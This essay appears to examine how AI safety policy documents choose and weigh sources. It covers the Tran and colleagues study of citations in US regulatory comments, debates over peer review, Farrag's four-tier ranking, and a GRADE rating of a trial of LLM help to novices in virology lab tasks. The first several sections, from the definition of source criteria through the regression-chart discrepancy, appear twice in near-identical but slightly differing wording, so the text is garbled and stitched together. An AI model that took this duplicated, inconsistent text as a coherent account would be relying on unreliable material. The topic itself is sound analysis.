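# Source credibility and standards of evidence in AI safety policy analysis

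## What source criteria are, and what AI policy documents cite

AI safety policy analysis studies the risks of artificial intelligence and what governments and companies should do about them. Think tanks, universities, consultancies, AI companies and public bodies produce it. Much of it combines tests, surveys and statistics that others have published. An analyst's source criteria are the rules for deciding which of those sources to use and how much weight to give each. Some authors state their criteria, while others write only a sentence like "we drew on credible sources such as industry reports and academic papers".

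A reader cannot learn from that sentence which reports the analysts read, how they chose them, who had checked them, or how much weight each one got when two conflicted. Some real papers are almost as vague. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which compares AI governance frameworks in several jurisdictions, takes its main data from laws and official documents and adds "academic literature, industry reports, and expert commentaries". Its account of data collection mentions database searches but names no database. The account is also written in the future tense and allows for expert interviews "if deemed necessary", so it is unclear whether any interviews took place.

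More prominent documents have used similar wording. After the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments backed a joint scientific assessment. Its first edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), acknowledges that not all its sources are peer-reviewed but says it is "committed to citing only high-quality sources". Readers can judge whether the report meets that commitment only if "high-quality" is defined.

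Other authors state part of their criteria. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) lists its search terms and describes its inclusion criteria as "straightforward": a source was included if it fitted one of the five levels around which the article is organised. That rule selects sources by topic and does not assess their quality. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026) assessed each source for relevance, clarity, depth and publication type, and kept those of high and medium quality. It also included white papers from bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, where these were "comprehensive and authoritative". Its description of this step does not explain how it separated medium from low quality or how it judged whether a white paper was authoritative.

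Some papers state their source criteria more fully, and do so briefly. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025) reports that its first author screened the literature alone, in May 2025, and searched two digital libraries, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library. Readers can therefore tell that nobody double-checked the screening and that the search left out most legal scholarship, since both libraries specialise in engineering and computing. *The EU AI Act is a good start but falls short* (2024), a study of the European Union's AI law and business, scored 100 reports and web documents, kept 26, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest, including vested interests and outdated information. Readers can dispute the choices made in either paper, which they can't do when a document says only that it used "credible sources".

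### Reliability, credibility and the kinds of source

The word "credible" in the stock sentence covers two separate judgements. The reliability of a source is how far one can expect its claims to be true, given its methods, record and interests. The credibility of a claim is how believable that claim is, given its support and whatever else is known. Many authors use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction matters when the two judgements differ. Suppose an anonymous blogger writes that a public chatbot gets a certain sum wrong, and includes the exact question. The blogger has no record to assess, but anyone can type the question in, so the claim may be highly credible. Conversely, if a respected laboratory publishes a result that conflicts with every other measurement of the same thing, readers have good reason to doubt it.

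The sources that AI policy analysts use fall into roughly these kinds:

- A journal or conference paper has passed peer review, meaning that other researchers assessed it before the journal or conference accepted it.
- A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. Most AI preprints are on arXiv, a server that physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists have long used to circulate work early. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist, now risk a year's suspension from it. That rule may catch carelessness. It doesn't test whether a result is right.
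- A developer report is a document in which an AI company describes or evaluates its own systems. The best-known type is the system card, which companies publish alongside a new model. The company has a conflict of interest: a stake in the result that could bias what it finds, publishes or leaves out.
- In a third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests the system. How independent it is depends on who pays and on how much access the developer allows.
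- A consultancy survey asks managers about matters such as how much AI their firms use and what they get from it. The consultancy often sells advice on the same subject.
- A forum post is an essay on a site such as LessWrong, where much discussion of AI safety takes place. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of governance practices on that site, asks readers to leave comments where they are confused. Any checking of this sort comes after publication, and only if somebody bothers.
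- An expert survey collects the judgements of specialists, often as ratings or probabilities. It is direct evidence of what the respondents think, and indirect evidence of what is true.

Grey literature is material published outside journals and conferences, such as reports, white papers and blog posts. Some authors include it deliberately. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), for example, included industry white papers on the ground that they often contain insights missing from academic literature.

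The kinds overlap, which makes a phrase like "academic papers" less definite than it sounds. A blog post from Bucknell University points out that some of the most widely cited papers in AI are unreviewed technical reports. Its example is the Qwen2.5 report, in which the developers of a popular family of models describe their own work. It is a preprint with more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar, and it is also a developer report. "Policy paper" is just as elastic. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford researchers tracked AI policy papers from 27 think tanks and academic centres, nine civil society groups and six firms, among them McKinsey, Deloitte and Google AI. (They give the total as 36, which is the sum of the first two groups only.)

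Citations that appear separate may also have a common origin, meaning that they all rest on a single dataset, experiment or statement. If a company publishes a figure in a system card, and a consultancy, a newspaper and a preprint all repeat it, an analyst who cites the last three has only one piece of evidence.

How much source criteria matter depends on what the reader intends to do. In the United States, a federal agency must generally publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court, so the agency needs evidence whose source it can defend there. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of what officials do with the comments. Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators and found that they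 valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argued that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a legally defensible record.

Regulators also need test results for a model both with and without its safeguards, so they can judge how the public product will behave and what the model could do if somebody got round the safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety disclosures of leading AI companies. They found that companies rarely ran both tests, used no standard methods, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy.

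A business usually has a narrower question, such as whether to buy a system or what a new law will cost. It needs to know whether a finding applies to its sector and to the version of the model on sale now, and it may accept much weaker evidence if it can cancel the contract in a month. The evidence threshold is the probability that a claim must reach before it justifies a given action, and it varies with the action.

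Analysts differ over what makes a source fit to use. Some rank sources by the review they have passed, so a journal article counts for more than a preprint, and a preprint for more than a blog post. Others ask who produced the work and who paid for it, and give most weight to producers with no stake in the answer. A third group accepts any type of source that scores well enough on stated criteria.

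### What commenters cite to US regulators

The most detailed count of what people cite when they try to influence AI policy comes from the same paper by Tran and colleagues, a preprint on the comments that organisations and individuals sent to US federal agencies.

The researchers, at the University of Washington, searched the official register of federal notices for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". They got 208 results and kept 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a guidance document. A docket is the public file that an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. The 40 dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments of less than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. That left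 2,664 comments, or about a fifth. The results therefore describe people and organisations that wrote at some length, and reveal little about ordinary members of the public who sent shorter comments.

The researchers converted each comment to plain text and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked the model's output against 101 comments that they had annotated by hand. Of the citation text that the model extracted, 80 to 82% matched the human annotation, and the model found 81 to 90% of what the humans had marked. The totals are therefore estimates. Comparisons between groups are probably more reliable, because the model did about equally well on links and footnotes, so a group's preference for one style has little effect on its total.

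The researchers sorted the citations into four types, mostly by rules such as whether a web address ended in ".gov". Of 26,540 citations, 14,403 went to websites, 5,364 to research articles, 5,095 to government resources and 1,678 to legal sources. The study therefore provides the least detail about more than half of the citations, because the "website" category includes news stories, company blogs and technical reports.

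Tran and colleagues compared groups using a regression model for counts that controls for comment length and accounts for some organisations commenting many times. The table shows the result alongside their figures on self-citation, discussed below.

| Commenter | Citations per comment at equal length (business = 1) | Share of cited research that is the commenter's own | Share of that own research in preprint |
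|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 15.6% | 64.1% (75 of 117) |
| University | 2.40 | 40.3% | 38.5% (178 of 462) |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 13.7% | 48.6% (87 of 179) |
| Government | 2.15 | 15.6% | 18.5% (5 of 27) |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 1.6% | 28.6% (2 of 7) |
| Individual | 0.62 | not given | not given |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and they cited mostly websites. In the model, their expected number of research citations was 83% lower than their expected number of website citations. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses. The researchers suggest a division of labour in which companies write informally and their associations cite the law.

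The paper gives two figures for universities' rate of citing research articles relative to that of businesses, 7.84 times in the text and 8.16 in a chart. The text is right. In the full results, the coefficient for universities is 0.348 and the additional one for universities citing research is 1.711. The model works in logarithms, so the ratio is exp(0.348 + 1.711), or 7.84. Other values in the chart are also wrong. For civil society groups citing research, for example, it shows 3.39, but the coefficients yield 3.47. My guess is that the chart came from an older run of the model, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

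## What source criteria are, and what AI policy documents cite

AI safety policy analysis is the study of the risks of artificial intelligence and what governments and companies should do about them. Think tanks, universities, consultancies, AI companies and public bodies produce it. Much of the work consists of combining tests, surveys and statistics that others have published. An analyst's source criteria are the rules for which of these sources to include or exclude and how much weight to give them. Some authors set out their criteria, while others only write a sentence like "we drew on credible sources such as industry reports and academic papers".

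A reader cannot learn from that sentence which reports the analysts read, how they chose them, who had checked them beforehand, or how much weight they gave each one when two conflicted. Real papers can be nearly as vague. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance frameworks in several jurisdictions, takes its main data from laws and official documents and adds "academic literature, industry reports, and expert commentaries". Its account of data collection mentions database searches but names no database. The account is also written in the future tense and allows for expert interviews "if deemed necessary", so it is unclear whether any took place.

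More prominent documents have used similar wording. After the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments backed a joint scientific assessment. Its first edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), acknowledges that not all its sources are peer-reviewed but says it is "committed to citing only high-quality sources". Readers can check whether the report meets that commitment only if "high-quality" is defined.

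Other authors state part of their criteria. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) lists its search terms and calls its inclusion criteria "straightforward", since it included any source that fitted one of the five levels around which the article is organised. That rule selects sources by topic and does not assess their quality. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026) assessed each source for relevance, clarity, depth and publication type, and kept those of high and medium quality. It also included white papers from bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, where these were "comprehensive and authoritative". The description of this step does not define the line between medium and low quality or explain how authority was judged.

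Some papers describe their source criteria more fully, and do so briefly. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025) reports that its first author alone screened the literature, in May 2025, using two digital libraries, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library. Both libraries specialise in engineering and computing, so they leave out most legal scholarship, and nobody double-checked the screening. *The EU AI Act is a good start but falls short* (2024), a study of the European Union's AI law and business, scored 100 sources from outside the academic literature, kept 26, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest, including vested interests and outdated information. Readers can see and dispute these choices, which they can't do when a document says only that it used "credible sources".

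### Reliability, credibility and the kinds of source

The word "credible" in the stock sentence covers two separate judgements. The reliability of a source is how far one can expect its claims to be true, given its methods, record and interests. The credibility of a claim is how believable it is, given its support and the other evidence. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction matters when the two judgements differ. Suppose an anonymous blogger writes that a public chatbot gets a certain sum wrong, and includes the exact question. The blogger has no record, but anyone can check the claim by typing in the question, so it may be highly credible. A respected laboratory can also publish a result that conflicts with every other measurement of the same thing, which gives readers good reason to doubt it.

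The sources that AI policy analysts use fall into roughly these kinds:

- A journal or conference paper has passed peer review, meaning that other researchers assessed it before the journal or conference accepted it.
- A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. Many AI preprints are on arXiv, a server that physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists have long used to circulate work early. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist, now risk a year's suspension from it. That rule may catch carelessness. It doesn't test whether a result is right.
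- A developer report is a document in which an AI company describes or evaluates its own systems. One common type is the system card, which companies publish alongside a new model. The company has a conflict of interest: a stake in the result that could bias what it finds, publishes or leaves out.
- In a third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests the system. How independent it is depends on who pays and on how much access the developer allows.
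- A consultancy survey asks managers about matters such as how much AI their firms use and what they get from it. The consultancy often sells advice on the same subject.
- A forum post is an essay on a site such as LessWrong, where much discussion of AI safety takes place. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of governance practices on that site, asks readers to leave comments where they are confused. Checking of this sort comes after publication, and only if somebody bothers.
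- An expert survey collects the judgements of specialists, often as ratings or probabilities. It is direct evidence of what the respondents think, and indirect evidence of what is true.

Grey literature is material that appears outside journals and conferences, such as reports, white papers and blog posts. Some authors deliberately include it and explain why. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) includes industry white papers on the grounds that they often contain insights missing from academic literature.

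The kinds overlap, which makes a phrase like "academic papers" less definite than it sounds. A blog post from Bucknell University points out that some of the most widely cited papers in AI are unreviewed technical reports. One example is the Qwen2.5 report, in which the developers of a popular family of models describe their own work. It is a preprint with more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar, and it is also a developer report. "Policy paper" is just as elastic. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford researchers tracked AI policy papers from 27 think tanks and academic centres, nine civil society groups and six firms, among them McKinsey, Deloitte and Google AI. (They give the total as 36, which is the sum without the firms.)

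Citations that appear separate may also have a common origin, meaning a single dataset, experiment or statement on which they all rest. If a company publishes a figure in a system card, and a consultancy, a newspaper and a preprint repeat it, an analyst who cites those three has only one piece of evidence.

How much source criteria matter depends on what the reader intends to do. In the United States, a federal agency making a rule must generally publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them before it issues the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of how officials treat these comments. Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former regulators from the Environmental Protection Agency and found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to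 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argued that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in law. A regulator therefore needs evidence whose source it can defend against a legal challenge.

Regulators also need particular kinds of results. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety disclosures of leading AI companies and found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, used no standard methods, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. Regulators need both tests because testing only the safeguarded model gives them little idea of what it could do if somebody got round the safeguards, while testing only the model without safeguards is a poor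 guide to the product the public will use.

A business usually has a narrower question, such as whether to buy a system or what a new law will cost. It needs to know whether a finding applies to its own sector and to the model version now on sale, and it may accept much weaker evidence if it can cancel the contract in a month. The evidence threshold is the probability that a claim must reach to justify an action, and it varies with the action.

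Analysts disagree about what makes a source suitable for either reader. Some rank sources by the review they have passed, so a journal article counts for more than a preprint, and a preprint for more than a blog post. Others consider who produced and funded the work, and give the most weight to producers with no stake in the answer. A third group accepts any type of source that scores well enough on stated criteria.

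### What commenters cite to US regulators

The same paper by Tran and colleagues, a preprint, gives a detailed count of what organisations and individuals cited in their comments on AI policy to US federal agencies.

The researchers, at the University of Washington, searched the official register of federal notices for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets, the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a guidance document. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. That left 2,664, or about a fifth. The results therefore describe people and organisations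 that wrote at some length and leave out members of the public who sent a paragraph.

The researchers converted each comment to plain text and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They then checked the model's output against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. Of the citation text the model extracted, 80 to 82% matched the human annotation, and the model found 81 to 90% of what the humans had marked. The totals are therefore estimates. Comparisons between groups are probably more reliable, because the model did about equally well on links and footnotes, so a group that prefers one style gains little from it.

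The researchers sorted the citations into four types, mostly by rules such as whether a web address ended in ".gov". Of 26,540 citations, 14,403 went to websites, 5,364 to research articles, 5,095 to government resources and 1,678 to legal sources. More than half of the citations are therefore in the least informative category, since "website" covers news stories, company blogs and technical reports.

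Tran and colleagues compared groups using a regression model that controls for comment length and accounts for some organisations commenting many times. The table shows the result alongside their figures on self-citation, which are discussed below.

| Commenter | Citations per comment at equal length (business = 1) | Share of cited research that is the commenter's own | Share of that own research in preprint |
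|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 15.6% | 64.1% (75 of 117) |
| University | 2.40 | 40.3% | 38.5% (178 of 462) |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 13.7% | 48.6% (87 of 179) |
| Government | 2.15 | 15.6% | 18.5% (5 of 27) |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 1.6% | 28.6% (2 of 7) |
| Individual | 0.62 | not given | not given |

Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation, and they mostly cited websites. In the model, their expected number of research citations is 83% lower than their expected number of website citations. Trade associations, which often represent the same firms, cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses. The researchers suggest that the two divide the work, with companies writing informally and their associations citing the law.

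The paper's text puts universities' rate of citing research articles at 7.84 times that of businesses, but a chart shows 8.16. The text is correct. In the full results, the coefficient for universities is 0.348 and the additional coefficient for universities citing research is 1.711. Because the model works in logarithms, the ratio is exp(0.348 + 1.711), or 7.84. Other values in the chart are also off (for civil society groups citing research, it shows 3.39 where the coefficients yield 3.47), which an older run of the model would explain. The difference for universities is too small to matter, since the chart's own uncertainty range for them runs from 4.56 to 14.60. A larger discrepancy is that the full results list 26 dockets while the paper elsewhere reports 40, perhaps because filtering left the rest empty.

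Of the 4,451 research citations whose status the researchers report, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints. They coded each paper by its status on the day the comment was submitted, so a paper that a journal published a month later still counts as a preprint. In a hand check of 180 papers, 94% of the codes were correct. The raw share of preprints ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but no difference between commenter types remained statistically significant after the model adjusted for comment length and repeat commenters. A commenter of any type who claims to rely on "research" may well be relying on preprints for much of it.

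Of the 921 distinct preprints, 401 (43.5%) later passed review. This percentage counts each preprint once, however many commenters cited it. The paper's discussion section gives it directly after the 41.9%, as though both were shares of citations, but multiplying them would give a number that the data do not support. The 43.5% will rise with time, because journals and conferences had not yet had long to consider the newest papers.

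Self-citation, in this study, means citing anything that the commenter's own organisation produced, from a blog post to a journal article. Earlier work on the food industry had led the researchers to expect it mostly from businesses, but they found it was widespread, with 55.8% of 779 commenters doing it at least once. However, 38 commenters accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An organisation's name is therefore a better guide than its type to whether its comments rely on its own work.

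When businesses cited their own research, however, 64.1% of it was in preprint, against 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues call this finding exploratory. The businesses' percentage rests on 117 citations, and its published range of 55.1 to 72.2% assumes that these are independent of each other. They probably aren't, because a few organisations do most of the self-citing, and two or three large AI companies could account for the whole difference. The paper's discussion section also states that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but the table above shows that universities did so far more.

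The paper concludes that comments alone offer little support for the fear of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. Citation counts are a weak test of that fear. A company with private knowledge of its own models has few public sources to cite for it, so the best-informed commenter might submit a short list of references. The paper also describes civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before a regulator, because those groups cite every type of source. But thirty references may all support the same position, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used them. They acknowledge this and treat the counts only as indicators.

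### Policy documents and academic papers about policy

Tran and colleagues note that their 41.9% for public comments is close to a finding by Suh and Byrne (2025). By their account, Suh and Byrne found that the citation of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The similarity is meaningful only if both teams counted the same thing in the same kind of document.

Choosing which kind of document to count is difficult. Overton, an index of policy documents launched in 2019, includes only documents written mainly for or by policymakers and issued by a policy-focused source. Such sources include think tanks and non-governmental organisations as well as governments, according to *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026). An academic paper about AI policy in a computing journal would not qualify, but academic papers are much easier to count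 because databases record their references.

Web of Science, one such database, has 1,535 US publications from 2024 that contain the words "AI" and "policy", and 580 of them (37.8%) cite at least one arXiv preprint. In 2015, only three of 108 did, and the share peaked at 50.4% in 2023. The 2024 share was 38.4% in Europe and 42.2% in South Korea. The growth is too large to be an accident, but the sampling is crude. The two keywords will catch a medical paper that mentions hospital policy in passing and miss a paper on AI regulation that never uses the word "policy". The measure is also crude, because a paper with one preprint among eighty references counts as much as a paper with fifty. This share of papers can't be compared with the share of citations in the public comments, even where the two percentages agree.

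Counts by publication status also don't show which research people choose to cite. Tran and colleagues point to work by Furnas and others on the scientific papers that US congressional committees and think tanks cite. Only 5% of those papers were cited by both sides of the party divide.

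## Ranking sources by the review they have passed

The argument for putting peer-reviewed work first is that officials and managers usually can't tell whether a paper on AI risk used the right statistical test or a fair benchmark, so they have to rely on someone who can. Peer review has a few such people check the paper. The rule is also easy to apply, because the reader only has to find out where a paper appeared, and it makes it harder for an analyst to pick whichever blog post supports the conclusion.

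### A defence of peer review, and the replies to it

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* makes a version of this argument. It is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with money and careers. The post criticises predictions that AI will soon match humans at most tasks. Its author, who has worked as a peer reviewer, complains that many of them rest on stories, forecasting models built from guesses, or evidence about a different question. The main example is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario with forecasting models attached.

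When a commenter asked what standard an argument should meet, the author replied that most papers sent to computer science conferences are poor and that review removes the most blatantly bad ones, so someone who doesn't know the field is safest with peer-reviewed papers. At work, the author often cites preprints whose methods look sound. The author also doesn't trust every reviewed paper, because journals and conferences often publish work with grave errors. In the author's view, the real test of a study is the criticism it receives after publication. The advice to rely on peer-reviewed papers is therefore meant for people who cannot assess a study's methods and have no time to wait for that criticism, rather than as a general ranking of sources.

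The author also argues that a study nobody has scrutinised is probably bad, because rejection rates show that more research is bad than good. But conferences also reject papers for lack of novelty or space, so rejection rates overstate how much work is wrong. Many preprints are also on their way to a journal or conference. More than two-fifths of the preprints that commenters cited to US regulators later passed review.

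Another commenter pointed out that referees check how a paper presents its findings, as well as the findings themselves. If *AI 2027* had been refereed, it would probably have had to state at the outset that its conclusions rested on its authors' judgement. This matters in policy work, where most readers see the conclusion but not the model behind it.

One commenter replied that peer review itself has little evidence behind it and pointed to large projects that tried to repeat published experiments, with disappointing results. A defender of journals answered that such failures call for more scrutiny, and that anyone who wants to replace journals with blogs and preprints must show that those do better. The defender is right that a poor filter can still be better than none. Measuring how much better requires data, some of which come from AI conferences.

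The longest exchange concerned whether a decision needs a minimum standard of evidence at all. One commenter argued that keeping the present policy is also a decision, and that people should compare the expected benefits of each option using everything they know. The commenter said that a share very likely to return 0 to 10% may well be a better investment than one very likely to return 1 to 2%, even though its return is less certain. The post's author replied that without a minimum standard people could find "evidence" for anything, as creationists do.

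A third participant suggested discounting uncertain estimates. Someone who picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by luck, and this problem, known as the optimiser's curse, gets worse as the estimates get noisier. The participant's rule of thumb was that if one cause is ten times more certain than another, the less certain one should count for a hundredth as much. This is approximately right only when the errors in both estimates are much larger than the spread of true values among the options. A standard correction, which assumes the average option has no benefit, multiplies each estimate by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is that spread and σ is the error in the estimate. If the two errors are 10 and 100 times τ, the multipliers are 1/101 and 1/10,001, a ratio of about 99. If the errors are a tenth of τ and equal to τ, the multipliers are 0.99 and 0.5,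 so the less certain estimate counts for about half as much as the other.

Weak evidence should count for less, but how much less varies from case to case. Ranking sources by the review they have passed discounts every preprint by the same amount.

### Four tiers of publication

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) applied one such ranking in a review of research on AI coding tools. The review began with 312 candidate sources. Reading titles and abstracts removed 184, and reading the full texts removed another 61. Those 61 included 28 duplicates or fresh analyses of data already in the review, 19 sources that gave too little detail about their methods, and 14 that barely dealt with the topic. Farrag then sorted the remaining 67 into four tiers, following a scheme that Garousi and colleagues published in 2019.

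| Tier | Type of source | Number | How Farrag treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Journal and conference papers | 29 | Primary evidence |
| 2 | Preprints that fully disclose their methods | 18 | Provisional evidence, with a caveat about review |
| 3 | Structured industry reports, such as McKinsey's | 12 | Supplementary evidence, with a note on conflicts of interest |
| 4 | Blog posts, practitioner analyses and vendor documentation | 8 | Evidence of what practitioners are discussing |

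This is a clear improvement on "credible sources", because readers can see that 38 of the 67 sources had not passed peer review. But the study that Farrag describes as the most rigorous in the literature counts only as provisional evidence under these tiers. It is a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which 16 experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools, although they had expected to work 24% faster. Farrag lists it among the important findings that a review limited to peer-reviewed work would miss.

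The opposite problem also occurs. Farrag explains the conflicting results on coding tools by three variables, including the programmer's experience. The claim that senior programmers lose time checking AI output rests on an article from DZone, a website where programmers publish articles. Under the tier rules, such an article can show what practitioners are discussing but cannot establish a finding, yet the paper used it to support one.

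The scheme also mixes review status with conflicts of interest. Tier 2 sits below Tier 1 because nobody has reviewed the work, while Tier 3 carries a warning because the producer may profit from the result. A company could move a study from Tier 3 to Tier 2 by posting it as a preprint, without changing its interest in the result. Farrag acknowledges that a single team did the screening and coding without an independent check.

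### GRADE, which starts from study design

Medicine has a more developed system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Assessing causality in epidemiology* describes it as the most widely adopted way to rate the certainty of evidence in systematic reviews and guidelines. Certainty here means confidence that an estimate of an effect is correct. GRADE rates all the evidence on one outcome together, regardless of which journals published the studies, so a single source can support one claim with high certainty and another with low certainty.

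Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, explain how to apply a simplified version. In outline, the steps are as follows:

1. Define the question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome.
2. Set the starting level. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies at low. The four levels are high, moderate, low and very low.
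3. Choose a threshold. This is either zero effect or the "minimal important difference", the smallest change that the people affected would regard as important.
4. See where the best estimate falls. If it exceeds the minimal important difference, the rating concerns the claim that the effect is important. If it falls short, the rating concerns the claim that there is little or no effect.
5. Move the rating down for any of five reasons: flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias), unexplained disagreement between studies (inconsistency), a mismatch between the studies and the question (indirectness), a wide range of uncertainty (imprecision), or signs that unwelcome results stayed unpublished (publication bias).
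6. State the result in fixed wording. A treatment with high-certainty evidence "has" a benefit, with moderate certainty it "likely" has one, and with low certainty it "may" have one. At the lowest level, the statement is that "we are very uncertain".

The rating can also go up. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* lists three grounds: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and cases where any likely bias would have hidden the effect. Its reviewers applied GRADE separately and in duplicate, a check that Farrag's review lacked.

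The choice of threshold can decide the rating. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of steroids for pneumonia, where trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 52 fewer to 6 fewer). If the smallest important difference is 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval includes unimportant effects and the rating drops a level. If it is 5, every effect in the interval is important and the rating stays the same. Two panels with the same data can therefore reach different ratings, but anyone can see that the difference comes from the threshold.

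### Rating a trial of AI help in the laboratory

One of the few randomised trials in AI safety research concerns a central worry in the field, that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which materials to use.

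The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 LLM users (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The paper is a preprint, so it would count as provisional evidence in Farrag's tiers. In GRADE it starts at high certainty because it is a randomised trial. There is little reason to lower the rating for risk of bias, because the people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in, and dropouts were balanced, with 13 LLM users and 12 internet users missing too many sessions. Participants knew which tools they had, but this is unavoidable in this kind of trial. GRADE's inconsistency criterion does not apply to a single study.

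Imprecision is a serious problem. GRADE uses absolute differences, and applying the ratio to the internet group's rate of 66 completions per 1,000 people gives about 14 fewer completions per 1,000 with LLMs, with an interval from 50 fewer to 107 more. If a regulator would regard a change of 20 per 1,000 as important, the best estimate is too small to matter, so the claim to rate is that LLMs made little or no difference. But the interval includes both an important decrease and an important increase, and in that case Guyatt and colleagues would usually lower the certainty by two levels. The resulting certainty is low, which means that access to LLMs "may" have made little or no difference.

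A regulator who cared only about changes of 60 per 1,000 or more would lower the rating by one level and write "likely". For a disease that could spread worldwide, a regulator would more plausibly choose a threshold well below 20 per 1,000, and the rating would then still be low.

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. For the main outcome, this claim is stronger than the data justify, because the interval extends to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. The trial was too small for an outcome this rare. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% requires about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

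Because so few completions limited what they could conclude, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that LLM help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. With zero effect as the threshold, the claim to rate is now that LLMs help. The interval includes a drop of about a quarter in the success rate, and if that counts as important, the certainty is again low and LLMs "may" help. The researchers designed this analysis after the trial, which is another reason for caution, although the alternative models they tried gave similar pooled estimates.

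The model also gives an 85.5% probability that LLMs help. Someone comparing expected benefits, as the forum commenter recommended, could use that number directly. GRADE reduces it to the word "may", which is easier for a lay reader but loses information.

A writer could quote other results from the same trial to support almost any view. LLM users did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended regularly, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. LLM users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. GRADE gives some protection against this selective quoting because analysts have to name the outcome before rating the evidence.

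#### What happens when the models change

The participants used models from mid-2025, which AI companies have since replaced. In GRADE this counts as indirectness. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel from the covid-19 pandemic. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then became dominant. Nobody had repeated the trials with the new variant, but laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. The expert panel decided that the original trials, though sound, were now only very indirect evidence, and strongly recommended against the treatments.

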